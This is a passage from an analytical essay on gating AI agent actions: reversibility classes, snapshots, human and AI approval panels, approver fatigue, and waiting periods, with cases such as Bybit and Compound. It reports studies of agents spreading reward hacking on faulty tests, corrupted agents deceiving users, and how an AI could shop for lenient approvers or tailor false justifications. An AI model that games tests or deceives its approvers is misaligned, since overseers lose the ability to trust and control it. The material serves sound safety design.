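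The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly damaged files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and 62.7% with auto mode. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The auto mode figure doesn't measure the product as Anthropic sells it, because the researchers used an OpenAI model as its classifier. But when they put Caper's check inside Claude Code, with the same models, harm fell to 6.9%, so seeing the tool's effects helped.

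This method can't safely test an action on someone else's system. The PocketOS deletion, for example, happened on Railway's servers. With the network off, Caper would have recorded only a failed attempt to contact Railway, and with the network on, the trial run would have deleted the database.

### Five classes of reversibility

An automatic check needs information about which mistakes people can repair. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes, each with a suggested policy. The examples below are illustrative.

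| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The old state is on record, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
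| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can access an account | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | Publishing private medical records | Never act autonomously |

An action's worst effect determines its class, and an unrecognised action counts as R4.

Assigning the classes was difficult. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools with AI assistance. Sufi then rated 148 of them, also with AI suggestions, and matched the draft on only 75. Most of Sufi's other ratings were higher than the draft's. Of the 31 tools that the draft called restorable, Sufi put only one in the same class. The disagreements partly reflected different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it. An organisation that uses the classes would need to settle those questions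 first, or two people could apply the same scale and give an agent very different amounts of freedom.

### What the classes would have stopped

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their scheme to 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks, all using an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of the runs, the benchmark had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The other 1,209 were harmless. Without rerunning the agents, the researchers counted the points at which a gate would have required approval, as it would for every action in class R2 or above.

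The planted attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of these to a particular action. The gate would have required approval before all 29 actions. A simple rule requiring approval before every write but never before a read would have covered 18 of them. In the harmless runs, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times.

All 11 extra cases depend on how the researchers treated web requests. The simple rule allows these requests because fetching a page looks like reading, but the requested address can contain private information, which then reaches whoever runs the site. The gate therefore treats a web request as R4 once an agent has read any data, unless the site is on an approved list. In this test, the list was empty. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web requests as ordinary reads, the gate caught 18 actions, the same number as the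 simple rule.

The choice is reasonable, because agents can leak data this way. But the improvement came from how web requests were treated, not from having five classes. The simple rule would probably have caught the same 11 actions if it had counted web requests as writes. All 11 came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, where agents used the web. The extra protection also raised the number of approval requests in the harmless Slack runs from 34 to 47.

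The replay suggests that the gate would do little to reduce approval fatigue. It would have interrupted about 22% of the tool calls in harmless runs, and only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a prompt. A pre-approved budget for R2 actions would reduce the interruptions, but the replay did not include one.

### Snapshots and compensating actions

Engineers can sometimes move an action into a safer class by saving the earlier state first. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) includes this among four principles for agent systems. In Fokou's open-source implementation, the agent can only propose actions, and a separate process checks them and carries them out. Before that process overwrites or deletes a file, it saves a snapshot of the contents and records which action prompted it. The user can then restore the file with one command.

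The agent can't modify the snapshots, and the apparent loss of PocketOS's backups showed that this protection is as important as taking them. Fokou's system keeps 100 snapshots by default, for up to 30 days, so an agent that overwrote another hundred files could make the system delete the one its user needed. In Fokou's tests, the system's checks blocked 98.9% of 280 simulated attacks under the default settings, but the tests didn't measure how well the snapshots work for recovery.

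Snapshots reduce approval prompts only if they cover the actions that trigger those prompts. Waghmare and Sufi simulated saving a copy of a file before an agent added text to it. Only 15 of 59 such edits met the study's conditions for private, restorable changes, and 14 of those were in the attacked runs. In the harmless runs, snapshots would have removed one approval request out of 1,904. An agent that mainly edits private files would benefit much more than these agents, which mostly handled tasks such as bookings, messages and customer accounts.

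Engineers can also plan a compensating action for each step of a task, to reverse or offset its effects. An agent that books a flight and a hotel for a conference could cancel both if the conference turned out to be full. This requires knowing that the agent is allowed to cancel and how much cancelling will cost. A budget that covers a $40 cancellation fee might not cover the loss of a non-refundable $2,000 ticket.

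### Where undoing fails

Neither snapshots nor compensation can undo a disclosure. Fokou accepts that snapshots can't reverse sent emails, published messages or calls to other companies' services, and recommends human approval for such irreversible actions.

One system that Wu and colleagues tested, YoloFS, shows the agent what its command changed and lets it undo the changes. On the 102 tasks with damaging tools, YoloFS cut the rate of harm from 71.6% to 35.3%. On a broader benchmark that included leaked credentials, harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks with YoloFS, slightly more than the 19.7% with no safeguard. The researchers attribute this to credentials that nobody could take back once the agent had sent them.

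Restoring an old state can also erase good work done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit four test files, then simulated a colleague changing a different paragraph. Restoring the whole snapshot removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work in all four files. Another method compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit, which preserved the colleague's work every time. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

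Such losses are easy to overlook because the restored system can look correct. In a database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. The researchers then undid the agent's action by deleting the table, which returned the database to its original state but also deleted the new row.

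## Whether approvers notice a dangerous action

Threshold approval stops a harmful action only if enough approvers recognise it as harmful. The examples so far assumed each approver lets 5% of bad requests through. Measured rates are much higher, and they vary enough between studies to change which approval rules are worth having.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers answered permission prompts as they worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

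People refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People's refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers had little reason to care, since they were not protecting their own code or their employer's data, and the prompts around the dangerous one were routine. The result is good evidence of how people click through a long series of dull requests, but weaker evidence of how three officials would handle a $2.4 million payment. Anthropic also doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly the fastest clickers, fatigue explains less of the decline than it seems to.

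Users do not always review an agent's actions carefully, even when the stakes are real. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, perhaps because they see each plan once, in ordinary language, before the work starts. This figure doesn't measure how often users notice dangerous actions, since they may reject a safe plan because they wanted a different design.

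### Clearer requests

Approvers did better in two smaller studies that gave them better descriptions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analysed the decisions of 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions the assistant tried went beyond what the user had asked for, and every prompt described the action in plain language. The 34 participants who had to approve each action blocked about 60% of the actions that went too far and let through 94% of those the task required. They were more careful when more was at stake. Thirty let the assistant phone the airport, 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling.

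*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that are dangerous because of earlier steps. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent has filled the file with the raw invoice rows that the user wanted to keep private.

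Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action cut this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log cut it to 32.5%. A fourth version gave the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. People using it approved 24%. Its advantage over the plain log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this is uncertain, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell, from 92% with the ordinary prompt to 86%.

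Both studies probably overstate how well approvers notice dangerous actions. Yan's participants faced bad actions 39% of the time and Hossain's 50%, so they soon had reason to be suspicious. None of the three experiments tested the case that matters most here, a rare and well-described request for a high-impact action from somebody who would suffer if it went wrong.

### What a panel of such people would catch

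The k-of-n formula gives very different results at these rates. If each person approves a bad action with probability q = 0.864, as Anthropic's testers did, and they err independently, a 2-of-2 rule lets it through with probability 0.864² ≈ 75%. A 2-of-3 rule lets it through with probability 3 × 0.864² × 0.136 + 0.864³ ≈ 95%, which is worse than the 86.4% for a single approver.

| Chance that one person approves a bad action | 2-of-2 | 2-of-3 | Three people, any refusal final |
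|---|---|---|---|
| 86.4% (Anthropic's testers) | 75% | 95% | 64% |
| 55.0% (Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt) | 30% | 57% | 17% |
| 40.3% (Yan, approving every action) | 16% | 36% | 7% |
| 24.2% (Hossain and colleagues, combined effect shown) | 6% | 15% | 1% |

The 2-of-3 rule is worse than a single approver when q is above one half. Majority voting amplifies the voters' usual tendency, so if each approver usually misses the danger, the panel will miss it even more often. Larger panels make this worse. With q = 0.864, a 3-of-5 rule passes 98% of bad actions.

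If any refusal is final, the effect reverses, because one alert person is enough to stop the action. Schrock's draft leaves unclear whether one approver can block an action that two others have approved, and this question is much more important than it first appeared. Even if every approver had a veto, it would take about 15 independent people as good as the testers to match the classifier. Halving q improves safety more than adding another signer, and the table shows that a better display can halve it.

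### Bybit

All these figures assume that people make mistakes independently. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by deceiving several people at once. The wallet released money only after at least three people had signed. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the attackers got past this rule without changing it. They compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, the service whose web page Bybit's signers used, and altered the page. The page behaved normally except when Bybit was about to move money from that wallet.

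The signers opened what appeared to be a routine internal transfer. The page displayed that transfer, but the instruction they signed was a different one that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Their signatures were valid and met the threshold, so the wallet executed the instruction.

Rivas and colleagues had to infer some of what the signers saw. The devices that held their keys may have displayed the real instruction, but in a form that people can barely read, and Bybit had legitimately signed something similar the month before. A careful comparison could have prevented the theft. The three signers all seem to have trusted the page instead, so their signatures were not independent checks. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* places the theft in a pattern with those at the exchange WazirX, which lost $230 million, and Radiant Capital, which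 lost $50 million. In each case the attackers targeted people and procedures rather than code.

The earlier example, in which something misled every approver for 1% of bad requests, has a general form. Let c be the probability that something misleads every approver about a bad request, and let F be the result of the k-of-n formula when nothing does. Then

P(bad action passes) = c + (1 − c) × F.

F can't be negative, so the total can't fall below c, whatever k and n are. Suppose c is 5%, each undeceived approver approves a bad action 24.2% of the time, and all approvers have to agree. One approver passes 28% of bad actions, two pass 10.6%, three pass 6.3% and five pass 5.1%. The fourth and fifth approvers together lower the rate by little more than one percentage point, and adding a hundred more would barely lower it further.

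The 5% is invented, and a single number is misleading for deliberate attacks. An attacker who controls the approvers' display will use it to deceive them, so c is close to 1 for the attacker's requests. Raising the threshold from three signers to six would probably not have prevented the Bybit theft, because all six would have used the same web page.

### Double-checking in medicine

Approvers can also fail together without being deceived, and the longest record of such failures comes from hospitals. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before giving it. At a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses through 5,140 doses. The hospital's policy required independent checks, in which neither nurse tells the other what to expect. Nurses did this for 36 (1%) of the 3,563 doses that required it. For 92.5% of those 3,563 doses, the first nurse told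 the second something beforehand, such as the name of the drug.

These checks made no detectable difference to the error rate. Nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one. The comparison was not randomised, and only 231 doses went without a complete check, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also can't show whether independent checks work, because they hardly ever took place. Where the policy left the choice to the nurses, they asked for a second check on about a quarter of doses, and made fewer errors with the check (29 per 100) than without it (37 per 100). Perhaps people ask for help when they have a real doubt, and their colleagues take it seriously.

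In a simulation with planted errors, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked caught them, compared with 2 of 22 pairs in the single-check group. Double-checking helped, but two thirds of the pairs who did it still missed the errors. Sometimes the first nurse was right to worry, but the second nurse reassured them.

In their systematic review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found little rigorous evidence that double-checking reduces errors. They describe how responsibility can shift between the two checkers until neither pays full attention, and how junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient safety organisation, defends independent checks when hospitals use them judiciously. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*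 responds to an earlier review with similarly discouraging findings. Almost all the disappointing evidence concerns checks that were neither independent nor selective, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

Laboratory work isolates the effect of independence more clearly. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search images for rare targets, as radiologists do, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. When second inspectors could not see the first inspector's marks, Cymek found no sign that either member reduced their effort. When second inspectors could see the marks, they spent significantly less time searching. Pairs still found more targets than people working alone, whether or not the second inspector could see the marks.

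For EP-QUORUM, Schrock recommends that valuable approvals with a fixed order show each approver what the earlier ones decided, so that a malicious service can't give them conflicting accounts. Cymek's results suggest that later approvers would then check less carefully. A system could get most of the benefit of both consistent information and careful checking by having software confirm that everyone received the same request, while hiding the decisions until everyone has made one.

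### Whether AI approvers are more independent

Filling some of the places on a panel with AI reviewers would avoid the boredom that people feel after 50 prompts. But AI reviewers share training data and methods, so they may miss the same dangerous actions.

Anthropic's counts suggest that people and an AI may find the same dangerous commands hard to spot. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of these, but they caught 6. The other 110 got past both, so adding a tester to the classifier would have cut the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

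Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap between models. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes,

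k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. However many similar models joined the panel, the value could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%.

The equivalent figure for people on these sentences was 5.8. The comparison slightly favours people, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct. Judging sentences is also very different from judging a deletion request.

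Better models may still make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models than among weak ones, and more among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of AI judge, built for scoring, also tended to err in the same places. The overlap persisted when the researchers switched to each vendor's more capable version.

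AI approvers that can read one another's work can also fail together because cheating can spread between them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and was told not to cheat to pass it. In one experiment, 4% of agents cheated when the shared record held only honest work, compared with 94% when it showed a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted. Labelling the cheat as rejected did not always stop agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated.

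Vaid's agents were writing code rather than voting on requests, so they are only loosely comparable to approvers. Their behaviour also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The reviewer's performance is encouraging because it was the same model as the agents that readily copied cheats, yet it recognised a cheat nearly every time when its only job was to judge one. That favours giving AI approvers no task except review, and no view of what other agents have done or decided.

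A sensible panel would therefore include both people and AI, use models from different developers, and give each reviewer different evidence. One reviewer might read the request, another might query the live system, and a third might check the original instruction. Counting nine similar models as nine independent approvers would badly overstate the protection they provide.

### Winning over several people

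An AI seeking approval for a dangerous action could argue for it or describe it falsely, rather than just rely on approvers missing the danger.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice false descriptions from an AI agent. They gave 303 people realistic jobs with the agent's help, such as choosing a candidate from a set of CVs, and secretly corrupted the agent. In one scenario, a hidden note in a CV biased its advice. Only 8.6% of participants noticed that anything was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Technical experts were often easier to fool, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. Even if any one of three approvers could veto an action, and each independently had an 8.6% chance of noticing the deception, all three would miss it 76% of the time.

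Approvers should do better than these participants, who had delegated a task and wanted it finished, because an approver's job is to look for reasons to refuse. Li and colleagues also measured deception rather than persuasion, since their agents did not have to overcome anyone's objections. The experiment shows that people are poor at spotting a trusted agent that has turned against them, but it doesn't establish how often an AI could persuade one doubtful approver, let alone three.

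The structure of the panel still affects how hard that would be. If the agent writes one justification for every approver, the same convincing falsehood reaches them all, so the chance that it works belongs in c. Private conversations could be worse, because the agent could adapt its case to each person and learn from each refusal. A longer list of approvers also helps the agent if it can choose whom to ask. Suppose each person approves a bad action 24.2% of the time. A 2-of-2 rule lets the action through 6% of the time, but an agent that needs approval from any two of five people succeeds 35% of the time.

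Several defences follow from this. The system can pick approvers at random so that the agent can't seek out the most agreeable ones. It can carry every refusal forward to later requests for the same action, and prevent the agent from contacting approvers privately. It can also withhold the agent's explanation, as Anthropic does for auto mode's classifier, but a good explanation helps people judge an unusual request. A compromise would be to show the explanation only after each approver has recorded a first opinion based on the facts.

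### Making danger easier to notice

After the Bybit theft, Trail of Bits recommended that signers check each transaction with a separate program on a separate, secured computer, and use machines reserved for signing. It was partly guessing at Bybit's arrangements from outside, but the advice doesn't depend on those details. Rivas and colleagues add that a simpler wallet, limited to the few kinds of transfer Bybit needed, could have shown each one in readable form. They also suggest an automatic service that compares signed transactions with a fixed policy.

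A second display helps more when the approvers are attentive. Suppose two people must agree, and each display misrepresents the action 5% of the time. If both people use the same display and each misses 2% of the dangerous actions it shows correctly, a dangerous action passes about 5% of the time. If they use separate displays that fail independently, it passes (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02)² ≈ 0.5% of the time, a tenfold improvement. But if each person misses 24.2% of the dangerous actions shown correctly, separate displays reduce the pass rate only from 10.6% to 7.8%. And if both displays get their description of the action from one server, an attacker can falsify both by compromising that server.

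Making requests rare should reduce fatigue, given how much worse Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts. Zhao and colleagues likewise advise hospitals to require double-checks mainly in higher-risk situations. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only the most dangerous drugs detected more errors than units that checked every drug, though a survey can't show that the policy caused the difference.

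Yan's participants were not more careful when they saw fewer prompts. One group wrote standing rules in advance and chose "ask me" for 81% of them. This group saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. The groups are not strictly comparable, because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already made the important decisions. The session also lasted only about 11 minutes, which is too short to learn much about fatigue.

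People also tend to miss things that seldom appear, a well-documented effect that Cymek describes. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, an approver who sees ten a week will wait an average of 19 years for the first harmful one. To counter this effect, airports insert fake weapons into baggage screeners' X-ray images so that screeners find something often enough to keep looking.

Approval systems could also plant dangerous requests, as Anthropic did in its study. The enforcement point would have to recognise each planted request and block it even if the approvers accepted it. The planted requests would keep people alert and replace the guessed value of q with a measured one. An approver who misses 2 of 20 planted requests might have a true miss rate anywhere from about 3% to 30%, so an organisation would need to combine results from many people. Planted tests can also show which part of a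 check people skip. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital exercise with deliberate errors, staff typically caught or avoided 6 of 8 hazards but carried out only 1 of the 7 steps in the double-check.

Recording review times takes less work, and Schrock suggests that an organisation could discount any approval that arrives too soon after the approver opened the request. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives a rough idea of what is too soon. People typically took 16 seconds over the ordinary prompt, where they approved most of the unsafe requests, and 33 seconds over the version that worked best. A minimum of, say, 20 seconds would catch the worst rubber-stamping, though an approver could wait that long without reading the request. Time spent is also a poor guide to the quality of a check. In the Sydney hospital, each double-check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, yet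 the required ones made no measurable difference to the number of errors.

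## Whether waiting prevents more harm than it causes

A delay protects people only if nothing gets worse while they wait. Keeping a storage volume for two more days before deleting it uses a little extra storage. If a missile is on its way or thieves are emptying an account, delaying the response gives them time to do damage. People who object to execution delays usually have emergencies like these in mind.

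### The case for speed

A missile that comes over the horizon 24 kilometres from a ship at 800 metres a second will hit in 30 seconds, and the ship's defences need some of that time to aim and fire. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people typically took 33 seconds to answer the clearest permission prompt. If twenty missiles arrived together, an approver would have twenty prompts to answer at once. Many warships therefore carry guns that can track and fire at incoming missiles automatically once the crew has switched them to that mode. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review many such weapons, but exempts supervised systems, such as these guns, that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks.

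In this case a false refusal can lead to the loss of the ship and everyone aboard. A false approval may only waste ammunition, though it could also bring down a friendly aircraft. Supporters of speed can add that people still make the decision, just earlier, when they switch the system on and tell it what to shoot at. This reply is strong because several officers could take their time over that choice. But it works only where someone can describe the right targets in advance, which is much easier for a fast object heading straight for the ship than for a database deletion that nobody wants.

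Cyber defence gives supporters of speed a similar argument, since automated attackers can act without waiting for approval. In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. They found them through a programme that gives open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted security models. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret until patches were ready, because such models can quickly turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack. The secrecy broke down shortly before the planned release, and on 21 October companies around the world rushed to install the patches. The Associated Press reported in *Websites struggle after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026) that the FBI advised operators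 who couldn't update immediately to take their sites offline.

A compulsory wait would have been dangerous that night. If attackers had a 1% chance of breaking into an unpatched site each hour, a 48-hour delay would have given them a 38% chance of getting in. Letting an AI agent install the patch within minutes would have been much safer, unless the patch was likely to do serious damage.

But the defenders had already waited about two months, which seems to have helped. As long as attackers didn't know about the flaws, the defenders could prepare patches without sites becoming less safe. This was partly luck, because some of the flaws were more than a decade old and somebody else could have found them first. Once the flaws were public, each hour of delay left unpatched sites at greater risk of attack. The FBI's advice also shows that operators could take a site offline instead of patching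 it immediately or leaving it exposed. Doing so is quick and easy to reverse, and it gives them time to test a patch before relying on it.

### A repair that had to wait

Delays are especially awkward for repairs, because a rule that holds up harmful changes also holds up the fixes for them. This happened at Compound, the lending service whose changes take at least a week. On 29 September 2021, Proposal 62 took effect, changing how Compound divided its rewards, paid in a token called COMP, between lenders and borrowers. A bug in the new code gave some users far too much. That evening, The Block reported in *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) that the bug put the rewards at risk but not customers' deposits or loans.

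Compound needed to stop the payments immediately and then repair the code. But as Blockworks explains in *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, any fix had to go through the same week-long process. According to Compound's newsletter, the repair, Proposal 64, took effect on 8 October. This was nine days after the fault appeared, even though the proposal received 1,037,107 votes in favour and none against.

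The $80 million was an early estimate of what was at risk, while the $100 million describes what was paid out by mistake, so the difference between them does not measure the loss caused by waiting. Some users also returned their tokens. Still, the people running the service knew it was overpaying users and had no quick way to stop it.

Proposal 62 had been through the same process of review, voting and waiting, and nobody had caught the bug. In this case the delay harmed Compound and gave it no protection. The delay may still be justified in general. Blockworks says it was meant to stop anyone from quickly forcing through malicious code, and we can't tell from one accident how many attacks it discouraged. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, rejected the suggestion that decentralised control was partly to blame.

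People also used the week to improve the repair. An earlier plan, Proposal 63, would have temporarily switched off all rewards. Compound's record lists it as cancelled on 6 October, although BeInCrypto reported that it had passed. Proposal 64 let Compound keep paying users whom the bug had not affected. It also kept users' claims from failing, as other services connected to Compound had requested. Stopping all rewards on the first day and then repairing the bug carefully would have been better than either plan alone. Compound's guardian could immediately suspend borrowing and transfers, but had no equivalent power over rewards. Rewards are easy to pay late, so there was little reason to require a week's notice before stopping them.

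### Pauses in trading

Exchanges use much shorter waits to stop automated traders from making one another's mistakes worse. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. FOW, a trade publication, summarises the regulators' findings in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., one large seller sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the level of the S&P 500 share index. The price of the contract fell 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange, CME, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, more buyers appeared and prices stabilised.

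The pause is meant to interrupt a chain reaction of automatic sales. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. According to FIA, a futures industry association, the pause gives buyers time to place new orders that match the waiting stop-loss orders.

CME Group (2010) said in a statement on the regulators' report that the pause ultimately led to the rally. CME was judging its own safeguard, and prices could have recovered without the pause, since the safeguard triggers only after a steep fall, when prices may be about to rebound anyway. The recovery was also incomplete. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but that far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. However, some individual shares, which this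 pause did not cover, went on to trade for as little as a penny. That fits CME's account, though the two markets differed in many other ways.

Five seconds would be useless to a panel of three officials, but it is a long time for trading software. An advisory committee to the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Members warned that it might be too short if major news were driving the fall in prices. Traders would then need time to understand the news as well as enter new orders.

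Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had no such pause when its order-routing software malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. The SEC, the main US markets regulator, found that Knight had left an unused function in the software and then installed new code incorrectly. Customers' orders triggered the old function, which could not detect when the router had filled an order, so the router kept sending more. In the first 45 minutes of trading, it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of about $170,000 for each second of those 45 minutes.

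A simple rule could have halted the router once it had sent, say, a thousand orders for every one a customer had placed. A false alarm would have cost Knight a few minutes of business. Knight also had a chance to prevent the loss before trading began. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale notes that Knight's system had already sent staff 97 automated emails identifying an error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Staff might still have missed the error if trading had started an hour later.

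Neither case supports making a person approve each trade. In the flash crash, the safeguard acted instantly and gave other traders time to respond. Knight needed something equally fast. A good pause can therefore depend on automation, and people who favor speed have as much reason to want such a pause as people who favor delay.

### The price of a rushed repair

The PHP patches also caused problems. On 17 November 2026, almost four weeks after the alert, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified communications began to fail. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed this to the patching, which caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected. The disruption lasted three days. *NSA continues response to interruptions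 in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) describes the agency staggering arrivals at its headquarters and closing the campus to most employees on the first evening. A source there confirmed Clayton's explanation.

It is less clear that haste caused the failure. The NSA said the trouble arose during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts could be true if technicians installed the patch during planned maintenance, but then they had weeks to test it. The failure would show that patches can break things, which is a reason to try them on a few machines first. It would not show that the agency moved too fast. The damage was also limited. Matishak's later article, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (2026), cites sources who said the outage had not reduced the agency's ability to support the president's trip to Asia.

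An internal classified network is harder for outsiders to reach than a public website, so its operators probably had more time to test the patch safely. A bank with a public login page might have had less. How quickly the same patch should be installed can therefore differ between two computers in one organisation.

Other outages that month show the limits of waiting. Microsoft traced its failure on 11 November partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. Several months of use had not exposed the defect, so waiting an extra week before installation probably wouldn't have helped. The month's failures are good evidence that some faults stay hidden until a later change triggers them. They provide little evidence that AI made everyone rush, since Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, and the government and companies involved found no evidence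 linking the failures.

### Whether anyone uses the time

In April 2022, a thief submitted a public proposal to transfer assets out of Beanstalk, a blockchain project whose users voted on changes to it. According to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, the proposal had to wait 24 hours before emergency approval was possible. The thief waited, then on 17 April gained voting power with a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays in a single transaction. Halborn, a security firm, says this gave the thief 79% of the votes, more than the two thirds required.

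The wait did not lead anyone to stop the Beanstalk theft. CertiK puts the total loss at about $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million. In *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the project's developers, Beanstalk Farms, put the loss at about $77 million, counting users' assets but not Beanstalk's own.

The wait was unwatched and also came too early, before the decisive vote. The transfer followed as soon as the attacker had enough votes. For most of the day, a reader would have seen a proposal that lacked the support it needed. The warning would have been much clearer if the day had started after the vote, when a proposal to move the project's money had suddenly gained 79% support. An AI agent's requests could have the same weakness if the wait begins when the agent proposes an action and people approve it only at the end. People should approve the action before the wait, and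 software can check at the end that the evidence still holds.

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, had no waiting period when thieves took about $280 million from it on 1 April 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes Drift as saying that an attacker had rapidly taken over its Security Council's administrative powers. The attack relied on durable nonces, a feature that keeps a signed transaction from expiring. Four Pillars, a blockchain research firm, reports that two of five signatures were enough and that Drift had set its time lock to zero, so the transfer of control took effect as soon as the second approval arrived.

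A one-day wait would have given the other three signers time to see that control of the platform was about to change hands, which they could hardly have mistaken for routine business. But as Beanstalk shows, this might still not have been enough, because a public notice helps only if somebody reads it and can cancel the action. Drift could have made named people responsible for reviewing such notices, sent the notices to their phones, and treated silence as refusal for a change this serious. An expiry time on signatures would also have helped by preventing an attacker from storing an approval until a convenient moment.

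People seem more likely to use a waiting period when the action's effects appear before they become permanent, as with Amazon's encryption keys. If Railway had disconnected PocketOS's volume immediately but kept its contents for 48 hours, the complaints from rental counters would have arrived while recovery was still easy.

### How long to wait

A simple model shows how the length of a delay depends on these facts. Let p be the chance that an approved action is harmful, and H the loss if it takes effect. Some harmful actions would look fine however long people had, so let d be the share that people could detect. Suppose that detecting one of these takes τ hours on average, and that people are equally likely to notice it in any hour, provided they haven't noticed it already. The share still unnoticed after T hours is then e^(−T/τ), where e is about 2.718. If each hour of waiting costs c when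 the action is good, the expected cost is

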